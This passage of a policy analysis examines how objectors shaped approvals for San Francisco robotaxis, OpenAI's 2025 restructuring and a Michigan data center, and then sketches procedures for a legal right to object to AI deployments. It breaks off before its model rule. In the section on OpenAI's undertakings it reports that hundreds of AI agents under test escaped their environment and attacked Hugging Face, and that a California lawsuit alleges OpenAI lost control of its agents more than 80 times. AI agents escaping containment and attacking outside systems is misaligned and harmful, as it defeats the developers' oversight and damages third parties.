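A company applies to the CPUC by filing an "advice letter". Anyone can protest, normally within 20 days, and the company then replies. Protesters can argue that the application breaks a law or contains serious errors, but they cannot reopen a policy the commission has already settled. Staff can approve routine applications, while those that call for judgment go to the commissioners for a vote. A protest can therefore change who decides, much as an adverse comment can in a bank merger.

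In November 2021 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, applied to offer paid rides in 30 driverless cars. San Francisco's transportation agency wanted the commission to refuse unless Cruise could prove that its cars could pull into parking spaces, according to Insurance Journal's *Agency in California Opposes Cruise Robotaxi Application, Citing Safety* (2021). Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, also filed a formal protest, according to Cruise's reply (2021). The commission approved the service, which ran in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

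The larger dispute began in December 2022, when Cruise and Waymo applied to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city protested both applications the next month. Its transportation agency, SFMTA, noted in *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) that Waymo had also asked for no limit on the size of its fleet. The city complained that driverless cars stopped unexpectedly in traffic, blocked buses and got in the way of firefighters. By its count, they had impeded first responders more than 50 times by August 7, 2023.

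The commission largely agreed that these were hazards. Its draft decision, as quoted by SFMTA, described cars that interfered with emergency scenes as hazardous for first responders. But the commission judged the applications by requirements it had adopted in 2020, which both companies met. It left the new safety and reporting problems to a later rulemaking, according to CPUC documents. It attached none of the conditions the city wanted.

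Mission Local (2023) reported that the commissioners approved both applications by three votes to one on August 10, 2023, after six and a half hours of public comment. John Reynolds, who voted to approve, had previously worked as a lawyer for Cruise. The decisions came about eight months after the applications, but it is unclear how much of that time the protests added.

Delay also hurt the companies less than it hurts a merging bank. Both could already give free driverless rides at all hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains. A refusal would have kept them from earning fares but not taken the cars off the street. On August 16 the city asked the commission for a rehearing and for a suspension of the approvals in the meantime, but the cars kept running.

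### Whether San Francisco had identified the risk

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

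The city's warnings fit some later events better than others:

| Event | Had the city warned of it? |
|---|---|
| August 17, 2023: a Cruise car and a fire truck collide, and the DMV has Cruise halve its fleet | Yes, it had complained about interference with emergency vehicles |
| October 2, 2023: a Cruise car drags a pedestrian | No, not this kind of failure |
| October 2023: the DMV accuses Cruise of withholding information about the crash | Partly, it had said that the reporting rules were too weak |
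| December 20, 2025: Waymo cars stall at dark traffic lights during a power cut | Yes, it had complained about unplanned stops |

San Francisco's main complaint was about cars that stopped in the road and stayed there, but the Cruise car did further harm to the pedestrian by moving out of the way after the collision. Conditions meant to keep streets clear would probably not have prevented that harm. Stricter reporting might have shown regulators sooner how the cars behaved after a collision, but nobody can tell whether it would have revealed this flaw.

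The objectors still identified a real pattern of failures from their own experience with fire engines and buses. The fire truck collision came only a week after the commission declined to impose conditions. After the October crash, the agencies could act without a protest because they had kept the power to suspend permits, but they took 22 days to do so.

### Later protests and new rules

Cruise's suspension did not make protests against Waymo more effective. On January 19, 2024, Waymo applied to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. San Francisco's county transportation authority, a taxi workers' group, and three local governments or their agencies protested. Staff received 81 supportive responses and approved the expansion on March 1 (CPUC, 2024). Approval took 42 days, compared with 241 for Waymo's earlier application.

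Local officials also sought more power from the state legislature. The mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, complained that cities like hers had "little to no input" into deployment, Smart Cities Dive reported. SB 915, a bill to give cities more control, failed in 2024. AB 1777, which passed that year, addressed some of San Francisco's complaints. Since July 2026, it has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law and let emergency officials order fleets to avoid an area. The CPUC opened a new rulemaking on driverless passenger service in August 2025.

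These changes may help San Francisco more than a successful protest would have, because they apply to every company. But the city waited years for them, and a neighborhood group without a city's lawyers and incident records would have had even less chance of getting them.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The charity would own shares in the company but no longer control it.

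Charity law gave two state attorneys general a say in OpenAI's recapitalization, although no AI law required the company to get permission. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. Delaware had authority because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operated and held charitable assets there. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

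OpenAI therefore needed both officials not to object. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round, so a long review could cost it money, just as one can cost a merging bank money.

Outsiders had no right to a hearing or to see OpenAI's evidence, but they could petition the attorneys general. On April 9, 2025, about 60 nonprofits, labor groups and foundations asked California to sue. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they made three requests:

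- halt the restructuring while the state investigated whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets
- establish the full value of those assets
- transfer them to one or more nonprofits with independent boards

The petitioners relied on a precedent from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only if the value of their assets went to independent foundations. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would oblige the attorney general to respond. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told the attorney general that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work.

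A second coalition, Not For Private Gain, focused more on who would control the technology. It wanted the charity's mission to keep legal priority over profit.

On May 5, 2025, less than four weeks after the petition, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), the coalition behind the petition, calls itself one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and OpenAI's reversal. But Delaware had opened its review in October 2024, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) suggests that California's investigation had also begun well before the petition. The coalitions may have strengthened the officials' position, but their influence can't be separated from the officials' own.

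### What the attorneys general obtained

Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for about 20 undertakings. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan:

| | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's control of the company | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
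| Company directors' duty | At best, balance the mission against profit | Consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Charity's share of the company | Roughly 9 to 19 percent, based on press reports | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion |
| State oversight of the business | Almost none | Regular meetings and advance notice of major changes |

The charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. No bank agreement includes a comparable direct power over deployment, and San Francisco never obtained one over driverless cars.

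The undertakings are also easier to enforce than KeyBank's community plan. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company, and must pay for any experts he hires to review the change. But only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties, so if OpenAI breaks a promise, the coalitions can only ask him to act.

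The petitioners did not get an independent charity. At first, all but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because the charity had never imposed its values on the business.

The financial terms are also still disputed. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity received a fair price for what it gave up. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, but the state's announcement includes no valuation.

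### The grant fund

OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits while the attorneys general were still reviewing the plan. An advisory commission that OpenAI had convened in April 2025 recommended the fund. The commission included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and held forums across California. Applications for the fund opened in September.

In December, about six weeks after the attorneys general agreed not to object, the OpenAI Foundation (the charity's new name) gave $40.5 million to 208 organizations. It later awarded the remaining $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

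There is a fairly good case that the fund benefits the public. Recipients could spend the money as they chose, and the average first-round grant of about $195,000 could help a local organization a great deal. PICO California, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, received $450,000. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition (*Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). A company trying to buy silence would be unlikely to offer those terms.

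Nonprofits that applied in September were still waiting to hear whether they would get money when the attorneys general made their decision, which raises the same problem of dependence as KeyBank's grants did. The sum was also only about 0.04 percent of the charity's $130 billion stake. Catherine Bracy, one of the coalition's leaders, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

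At the same time, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications and evidence of ties to Musk. Coalition members saw this as intimidation. A company defending a lawsuit may have a legitimate reason to ask whether its opponent funds its critics, but a small group would still have to pay a lawyer to respond.

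PICO's experience suggests that the grants did not silence everyone who took them, but it is weak evidence about organizations that had not yet spoken. Nobody appears to have compared what successful and unsuccessful applicants said about OpenAI before and after the awards.

### How OpenAI has kept its undertakings

Most public assessments come from OpenAI's critics, who have had limited information. The table draws on Not For Private Gain (September 2026) and EyesOnOpenAI's later *OpenAI Report Card*.

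| Undertaking | Record |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can halt a release | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice |
| A second director serves only on the charity's board within a year | OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline |
| The company gives the charity the staff and resources it needs | No public sign by September 2026 of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
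| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | No report by early September 2026, before the first was due |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Disputed, especially after an incident in July 2026 |

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses the power the undertakings protect. He said the company had not resisted the delays. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

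The July incident showed the limits of that power. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but its clearest power is to stop a release, and this harm happened before any release. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

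In November 2026 California sued both the charity and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the memorandum. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

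California could have brought those claims without the 2025 agreement. The agreement may still help the state understand OpenAI, since it requires senior staff to be available for quarterly meetings. Yet California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents, so regular access has evidently not given the state all the information it wants.

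EyesOnOpenAI has had to keep asking officials to act. In May 2026 it urged California to revisit the deal and commission an independent valuation. In July its leaders asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's planned stock offering until the company fully disclosed the risks of its unusual structure.

### Data centers and local permits

Residents often have more power over data centers than over the AI that runs in them. A developer that wants to build a data center on farmland usually needs the local government to rezone the land. It may also need approval for its site plan, water supply and backup generators. Elected officials make many of these decisions after a public hearing, and voters can remove those officials.

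Neighbors can also sue more easily than bank customers can, because judges recognize noise and falling property values as concrete injuries. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning that Prince William County had approved 20 months earlier for the Digital Gateway, a vast data center project, because the county had not given proper public notice.

Such delays are expensive. If a developer has spent $1 billion on land and equipment and pays 8 percent a year in financing, a 60-day delay costs it about $13 million ($1 billion × 8% × 60/365), excluding lost revenue.

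After a local refusal, a developer may still move or redesign the project instead of abandoning it. The same month, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a proposed data center called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed less water.

### The agreement in Saline Township

In Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, a refusal turned into an agreement. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center on about 575 acres there. After residents objected, the township board voted 4 to 1 in September 2025 against rezoning the land.

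Related Digital and the landowners sued within days. Michigan law bars a township from completely excluding a lawful land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and the developer argued that Saline had done so. Facing an expensive case that it might lose, the township settled in October, and the data center went ahead. Later that month, OpenAI and Oracle announced that the data center would be part of Stargate, their joint data center program.

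The developer agreed to pay about $14 million toward local fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund. It also accepted limits on noise and future expansion, and agreed to a cooling system that recirculates its water. The payment is about 0.2 percent of the project's announced $7 billion cost. In the earlier example, a delay of about 64 days would cost the same amount.

The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court has adopted as its order. If the developer ignores the noise limit, the township can ask the judge to enforce it without first proving that a contract exists. This makes the settlement stronger than most bank agreements, and its terms are easier to check than a lending target.

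But residents were not parties to the lawsuit, so they depend on the township to enforce the judgment. The settlement also bypassed their right to a referendum. Michigan voters can petition for a vote on a township's rezoning, and the petition suspends the rezoning until the vote, but they cannot force a vote on a consent judgment. So even after residents persuade a board to refuse a project, a developer with a plausible lawsuit can get it approved through a settlement without facing a referendum.

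The other major approval gave residents less influence. In December 2025 Michigan's utility regulators approved special contracts to supply the site with electricity. The state's attorney general and other critics had wanted a full hearing with evidence and cross-examination, but the regulators did not hold one.

### Why control of a building is not control of a model

The township could limit the noise from OpenAI's servers, but not what the models running on them do. Zoning law lets local governments regulate the effects of land use, such as traffic, noise and demand for water. A township would probably exceed its powers if it tried to ban a local data center from being used to screen job applicants.

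Such a ban would also be easy to avoid, because the same servers can run thousands of different applications and the operator can move a particular one to another site in seconds. The Michigan residents, who have the power to delay, may have no particular interest in how employers use AI, and a quieter cooling system in Michigan does not help a rejected job applicant in Ohio.

Opposition to data centers could still affect AI as a whole by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. That might slow both harmful and beneficial uses, but it would not make models safer or give anyone a way to appeal an automated decision.

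### How the three outcomes compare

| | Driverless taxis, 2023 | OpenAI | Saline Township |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | Permit to charge fares | No objection from two attorneys general | Rezoning |
| What outsiders could do | File a formal protest | Petition the attorneys general | Speak at hearings and put pressure on elected officials |
| Who bargained with the company | Nobody | The attorneys general | The township |
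| Result | Approval without the city's conditions | Restructuring with about 20 undertakings | Construction with payments and limits |
| Who can enforce the terms | State agencies | The attorneys general | The township, through a court |

All three projects went ahead, and the affected people did not negotiate the terms of any of them. Any concessions the company made were to a public official who could block the project or take it to court. The objectors mainly helped by supplying evidence and making it politically harder for the official to approve the original plan.

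The strength of the objectors' formal right does not explain the results. San Francisco had lawyers, detailed incident records and a recognized right to protest, yet it won no conditions. OpenAI changed its plan substantially, although its critics could do little more than write letters. OpenAI faced a funding deadline and two officials willing to object, while Cruise and Waymo had already met the rules by which the commission judged them.

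The law governing each approval also limited what anyone could win. Charity law applied to OpenAI's safety decisions only because safe AI was part of the charity's purpose. A rival founded as an ordinary company could have reorganized without giving either attorney general the same chance to intervene, however dangerous its models were.

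## Designing a right to object to an AI deployment

San Francisco, OpenAI's critics and the residents of Saline Township all relied on rights that lawmakers had written for other purposes. A legislature could instead create a right to object to AI deployments. It would have to decide which approval the right applies to, who may use it, what they must prove and what they can win. Regulators of broadcasting, nuclear power and electricity have already faced several of these questions.

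### Where the banking model falls short

The CRA protest is a useful starting point, but AI differs from banking in five ways that affect the design:

| | Bank merger | AI system | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Branches in known communities | Users and victims in many countries | Someone to speak for people outside the regulator's territory |
| Basis for comparison | An assessment area with data on other lenders | No equivalent area | A population defined by how the system is used |
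| Evidence | Mortgage records that anyone can examine | Test results that could help attackers | Controlled access to secret material |
| Change | One merger | Frequent updates | A threshold for changes that need a new approval |
| Victims | Existing customers | Possibly nobody yet | Someone with a duty to represent people at future risk |

The closest substitute for an assessment area is the group of people the system makes decisions about. If a state uses AI to flag benefit claims for fraud checks, everyone who files a claim belongs to that group, and the regulator can require error rates for different kinds of claimant. A general-purpose chatbot has no such group, so an objector would have to challenge a particular use or danger.

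It is hard to decide whether a right to object should cover model updates. If a developer updated its model every month and each update opened a 60-day period for objections, at least one approval would always be unsettled. If updates were exempt, the developer could win approval for a weak model and then replace it with a much stronger one.

Future harms are even harder to use as grounds for an objection. A model that might help someone attack a power grid puts millions of people at slightly greater risk, but none of them can show an injury that sets them apart from the rest of the public.

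### Proposals for group rights over AI

In *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (2024), Jeni Tennison looked for gaps in British law. Tennison founded Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. For her report, the law firm AWO analyzed three hypothetical systems that affect people without using their personal data.

In one example, London's police use anonymized crime statistics to decide where to patrol, and officers end up searching more people in neighborhoods with many ethnic minority residents. Data protection law gives the residents no rights over the system, because the data is not about them as individuals. They could ask a court to review it, but only within three months of the system's introduction or of a specific decision. They would also need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and would receive no compensation if they won.

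Tennison proposes several rights for groups and rates how feasible it would be to put each into law. The main ones are:

| Right | Power it would give a group | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation during an impact assessment | To influence the design, though the organization still decides | High |
| Redress for group harms | To seek a remedy after the system has caused harm | High |
| Information about the system | To find out that it exists and how it works | High |
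| Independent review | To have a regulator examine the system | Medium |
| Use of the community's own data | To have its evidence considered | Medium |
| Control over data | To refuse consent to some uses | Low |

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want to give communities more power than this through a "Right to AI", which would let them help set the goals, data practices and acceptable risks of AI systems. They describe four levels of public control. At the lowest, people are merely consumers who can send feedback. Companies run the second level and governments the third, both with some public input. At the highest, citizens' assemblies oversee deployment, and communities may own training data through cooperatives or trusts.

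The paper's more modest, practical recommendation is that cities set up local AI councils, which would begin as advisers and might later gain the power to decide. The paper leaves open who would pay for them.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) applies the idea to AI that cities use to plan streets and public spaces. Residents would have rights to notice, participation, documentation and a way to contest the system. The city's contracts would provide for audits, state what triggers a new review, and include an expiry date. This version may be the easiest to adopt, because a city that buys software can already refuse to sign or renew the contract. It would not help someone rejected by a private employer's system.

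In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2024), law professors Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri come closest to proposing a right to object. They argue that the law should treat affected groups as holders of rights, not just as people to consult. They call for a group right to contest AI systems and for ways people can exercise their existing individual rights together.

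These proposals differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Most of Tennison's rights leave that decision with the organization or a regulator, while a citizen-controlled council would take it over. A legislature that adopted any of these proposals would still have to write the procedure.

### Choosing the approval

A right to object could attach to any of three decisions:

- **The release of a model.** An objection at this point can protect everyone the model might affect, before any harm occurs. But the two sides have to argue about uses that nobody has tried yet, and most of the people at risk won't know that the decision concerns them.
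- **Its adoption by a particular organization.** A hospital's patients or a state's benefit claimants are easy to identify, and they know local facts that the developer does not. There may be thousands of such decisions, so the right has to be limited to serious uses.
- **Its renewal or expansion.** By then the system has a record. The D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), a case about a television license, called public participation especially important at renewal, because viewers had by then seen at least three years of the station's work. But renewal comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

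For hiring, credit, medicine and public benefits, it is probably best to allow objections at both adoption and renewal, since the affected people can be found and most mistakes can be corrected. For a model that could do catastrophic damage, it is better to allow objections at release, because afterward the harm might come from a user no regulator supervises.

An update should need a new approval only if it changes something the first approval depended on. Examples are a new use, a new group of people, less human supervision, or a marked drop in accuracy. The regulator should watch for developers that split one large change into several small ones, and for many objections that all arrive after the harm they describe.

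### Who may object

The 1966 case concerned WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi. Viewers had complained about it since 1955, when it allegedly cut off a network program on race relations and showed a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". In 1964 a church organization, a local congregation and two civil rights leaders asked the FCC, the broadcasting regulator, not to renew WLBT's license. They had monitored a typical week of programs to show how rarely Black people appeared, although almost 45 percent of the people in the station's main broadcast area were Black.

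The FCC would not admit them to the case, saying their injury was no different from the general public's. It then renewed the license for one year without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit reversed this decision, pointing out that the FCC's approach gave standing to a manufacturer that competed with a station's owner only in selling appliances, but not to the people who watched the station.

The court required the FCC to admit one or more of the petitioners as "responsible representatives" of the audience, and suggested that churches, unions and civic associations could often play this role. The FCC could decide which groups to admit and how many it needed, and could make them combine their petitions.

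The petitioners won after five years. The D.C. Circuit struck down the station's license in *Office of Commun. of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), and later decisions listed by Syfert quote the court's finding that the agency's conduct was "beyond repair". One famous case can't show how often viewers succeed.

The FCC feared a flood of objectors. The court replied that such fears rarely come true, because taking part in a case is expensive. Expense is a weaker barrier now that software can write a plausible petition in minutes, and it keeps out poor groups along with frivolous ones. An AI regulator would do better to limit the number of objections by requiring good evidence and combining similar ones.

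Choosing representatives is difficult because affected people often disagree. Tennison cites the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's warning that group rights could favor a majority over a minority. More police patrols, for example, may reassure some residents of a neighborhood but feel oppressive to others.

Mushkani found similar disagreement when small groups of Montréal residents rated pictures of streets. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. An organization that objects should therefore have to state whom it consulted and where those people disagreed.

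People abroad and people at future risk need a different representative. One option is a public advocate, a government lawyer with a legal duty to represent them. Another is to let a few organizations with relevant expertise object on their behalf, such as a hospital association worried about cyberattacks. An advocate may hesitate to oppose a project that the government favors, so it is safer to allow both.

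If the same few organizations appear in every case and the people they claim to speak for keep rejecting them, the regulator is admitting the wrong representatives.

### What an objection must show

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets a much higher bar than the banking regulators do. Its rules as of July, given in eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* (2026), require anyone who wants a hearing to have an interest that the decision could affect. A city, county, state or tribe with the reactor inside its boundaries meets this test automatically.

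The objector must also submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that the application is wrong or incomplete. The table shows how the requirements for a contention apply to the system that flags benefit claims.

| The objector must | Example |
|---|---|
| State a specific issue | The system wrongly flags too many seasonal workers |
| Explain the basis for it | It treats irregular income as a sign of fraud |
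| Stay within the scope of the case | The state plans to use it on all claimants, including seasonal workers |
| Raise something that matters to the decision | The regulator must find that the system treats claimants fairly |
| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | During a trial, 40 seasonal workers won appeals after the system flagged them |
| Identify the disputed part of the application | Section 6 reports equal error rates but no test on seasonal workers |

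An objector can also win a hearing by showing that the application leaves out something the law requires. This would suit AI well, because an outsider who doesn't know how a system would perform with wheelchair users may still be able to prove that the developer never tested it on them.

The NRC adopted this test after experience with long hearings. According to an NRC history, the agency admitted some people who had no legal right to take part, but tightened the rules on contentions to prevent abuse. The same combination makes sense for AI, where a regulator could admit many kinds of people but require each to identify a real problem.

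The NRC also treats the signature on a filing as a promise that the filing is not meant to cause delay. This deters hold-up with little administrative effort, although motive is hard to prove.

A strict test may favor objectors with lawyers. A claimants' group could find a fault and still fail because it did not cite the right section. The regulator's staff could reduce this risk by telling objectors what is missing and giving them one chance to correct it. To check whether the test is too strict, the regulator can compare the objections it rejected with later incidents. If those objections repeatedly turn out to have been right, it should relax the test.

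### What evidence objectors may see

Nobody can dispute section 6 of an application without reading it. The simplest option is to publish everything, but this could expose patients' records, trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Publishing only a summary protects this information but lets the applicant choose what its critics see.

The NRC takes a middle course. Under the rules in eCFR, people who may need security-sensitive information to prepare their case can request it, and the agency can set procedures and deadlines for those requests. An AI regulator could adapt this by dividing the evidence into three files:

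| File | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose of the system, affected groups, error rates, human supervision, past incidents | Anyone |
| Confidential | Detailed test results, training data descriptions, contracts | Objectors' lawyers and experts who promise not to disclose it |
| Secure | Methods that could help someone carry out an attack | Experts with security clearance, on government premises |

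An expert who has seen the secure file cannot tell the objectors she works for what is in it. The regulator should therefore publish a plain summary of every secret finding it relies on, such as "the safeguards failed in 3 of 50 attempts". It should not use a secret test to justify approval unless at least one of the objectors' experts could examine the test.

Companies and agencies will be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the confidential file, so an independent official should be able to move them to the public one. The US government, for example, withheld its whole framework for reviewing frontier models rather than just the hacking tests.

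### How long objectors have

The NRC normally allows at least 60 days to request a hearing, or 20 days when a license changes hands. The hearings have taken much longer. NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal published in March, acknowledges that the agency sometimes substantially exceeded its nonbinding target dates. Hearings on the evidence generally began only after the staff had finished their own review.

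The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalized new hearing rules in October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that a hearing will start as soon as practicable after the agency admits a contention, while the staff review continues. The NRC aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. The rules were due to take effect in early December, so there are no results yet.

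In March the NRC projected that its changes would save $51.7 million over five years. The estimate covers the cost of proceedings and does not show whether faster hearings will miss safety problems. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the proposal left the tests for interest and contentions largely unchanged but greatly changed the time limits. An objector would therefore have to produce similar evidence in less time. The proposal also asked for more information at the start.

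Even a six-month hearing would be too slow for many AI deployments. If a company replaces its model every six months, a year-long hearing would end after two newer versions had come out. A better target is 30 days to object and a decision within 90 days of the notice. To meet these deadlines, the applicant would have to publish its evidence on the first day, and the regulator would have to investigate while objectors prepare.

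A fixed deadline also removes the leverage that comes from delay, as the earlier formula showed. This is an improvement if the regulator is willing to refuse applications or impose costly conditions, because strong objections then carry more weight than weak ones.

Some harms appear only after approval. Tennison points out that evidence of bias may take months or years to gather, and argues against time limits on claims about group harms. The law can address both problems by setting a short deadline for objections before approval, but letting people reopen the case later if they find new evidence.

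The NRC proposal contains a useful safeguard against delay. A late contention could hold up a license only after the presiding officer found that it was timely and based on new and materially different information.

The legislature must also decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval would give applicants a reason to overwhelm the staff with paperwork, and automatic refusal would give objectors the same incentive. A safer rule would let either side ask a tribunal to order the regulator to decide within two weeks. If such orders become routine, the regulator needs more staff or a longer deadline.

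### Who pays for their work

A good objection to an AI system may require a statistician and a security expert as well as a lawyer. If objectors have to pay all their own costs, mostly wealthy organizations and business rivals will take part. If the applicant funds objectors voluntarily, it can favor friendly groups.

California offers a third option in cases about electricity, gas, water and telephone service. Under the state's Public Utilities Code, a group that represents customers can recover the reasonable cost of its lawyers and experts if it meets two main conditions. It must show that taking part without payment would cause it significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, meaning that the state utilities commission adopted at least part of one of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations.

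A group normally announces early in the case that it plans to claim payment, and submits its bill within 60 days of the final decision. The commission checks the hours and compares the rates with what similar professionals earn. The utility then pays and can usually pass the cost on to its customers.

The California rule pays a group only for arguments that affect the decision, even if the group does not settle with the company. California's State Auditor concluded in 2013 that the commission generally awarded compensation as the law required, despite administrative weaknesses. The audit does not show whether the groups' work produced better decisions.

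The main drawback is that the money comes late and is uncertain. Suppose a patients' group would have to spend $60,000 to challenge a hospital's AI system and has a 50 percent chance of qualifying for payment. On average it would lose $30,000, even if its objection were reasonable. An AI regulator could use a fee charged to all applicants to pay part of a group's budget in advance once its objection passes the first test. The group would keep the advance even if it lost, unless it had misled the regulator.

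The regulator should publish who receives the advances. If a few experienced organizations receive almost all of the money, the advances are too small or the forms too complicated for anyone else.

### What objectors may ask for

An objector could ask the regulator to refuse the application, but a condition on approval will often solve the problem with less disruption. The claimants' group might ask for a test of how the system handles seasonal workers, a human check before the state stops a payment, or a limit on the error rate. For a frontier model, a hospital association might ask for early access to security fixes.

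The law could let objectors demand anything, as in bank mergers, where objections about lending have led to grants and hiring promises. That gives the two sides more to trade, but it also makes hold-up easier. For AI, the case is stronger for limiting demands to measures that would prevent, reveal or repair the harm the objector alleges. The limits on payments to objectors described earlier would also apply.

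Affected people can sometimes improve a system as well as restrain it. Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations together designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In a test on historical data, the algorithm favored organizations in poorer areas with less access to food more than human decision-makers had. This is only one project, and its participants shared a goal, while opponents in a licensing case may not. Still, an objector should be able to ask for a role in redesigning or testing a system.

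A settlement that provides grants and training programs but leaves the alleged error rate untouched suggests that the parties have traded away the objection.

### Who decides

The regulator's own staff know the system best, but they may have spent months working with the applicant and may already favor approval. In most reactor cases, the NRC uses a licensing board, which it describes as independent and as having legal and technical expertise.

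Under the Right to AI, a citizens' council might eventually decide instead. Supporters argue that engineers have no special authority on questions of values, such as how many false fraud accusations are acceptable. Critics reply that local councils may lack expertise, follow local prejudices and produce conflicting rules. Mushkani and colleagues accept that in fields such as medicine, citizens might set the goals while specialists handle the technical details.

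An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. An independent panel would decide disputed facts, such as whether the system flags seasonal workers twice as often as others. The head of the regulator, who answers to elected politicians, would decide whether that difference is acceptable and explain why. A council of affected people could publish its advice before that decision, and the regulator would have to respond to it.

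The panel's written reasons make it possible to judge whether this works. If they mostly repeat the applicant's reply, the panel is adding little. If its factual findings always support what the agency wanted, the panel is probably not independent.

### Who may appeal

A company can almost always go to court when a regulator refuses its application, because the refusal costs it money, but people who object to an approval often can't. This gives the regulator a reason to approve, since only a refusal is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

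In the United States, the 1966 broadcasting case does not solve this problem. The parties in that case assumed that the same test governed who could take part before the FCC and who could appeal. In 1992, the Supreme Court set out the demanding injury test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* that has also stopped CRA objectors. *What is Left of Listener Standing?*, a law review article, argues that listeners' right to sue cannot be justified under *Lujan*, although the D.C. Circuit had not expressly overturned that right.

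A legislature can avoid part of the problem by creating an appeals tribunal inside the executive branch. The constitutional limits on federal courts do not apply to this tribunal, so it could hear any objector that took part in the original case. Objectors with a concrete injury could then go to court. State legislatures have more freedom, because each state sets its own rules on who may use its courts.

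Whoever designs the process must also decide whether the system may operate during an appeal. Under the NRC proposal, the presiding officer's decision would take effect by default even if someone had appealed. This prevents a losing objector from using an appeal to cause delay, and it suits AI systems whose mistakes can be reversed. If a mistake could not be reversed, the tribunal should be able to suspend the approval for a short, fixed period. If a tribunal goes several years without overturning an approval, it should receive an outside review.

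### A model rule

The following rule combines these choices. The numbers are starting points that a legislature should adjust after a trial.

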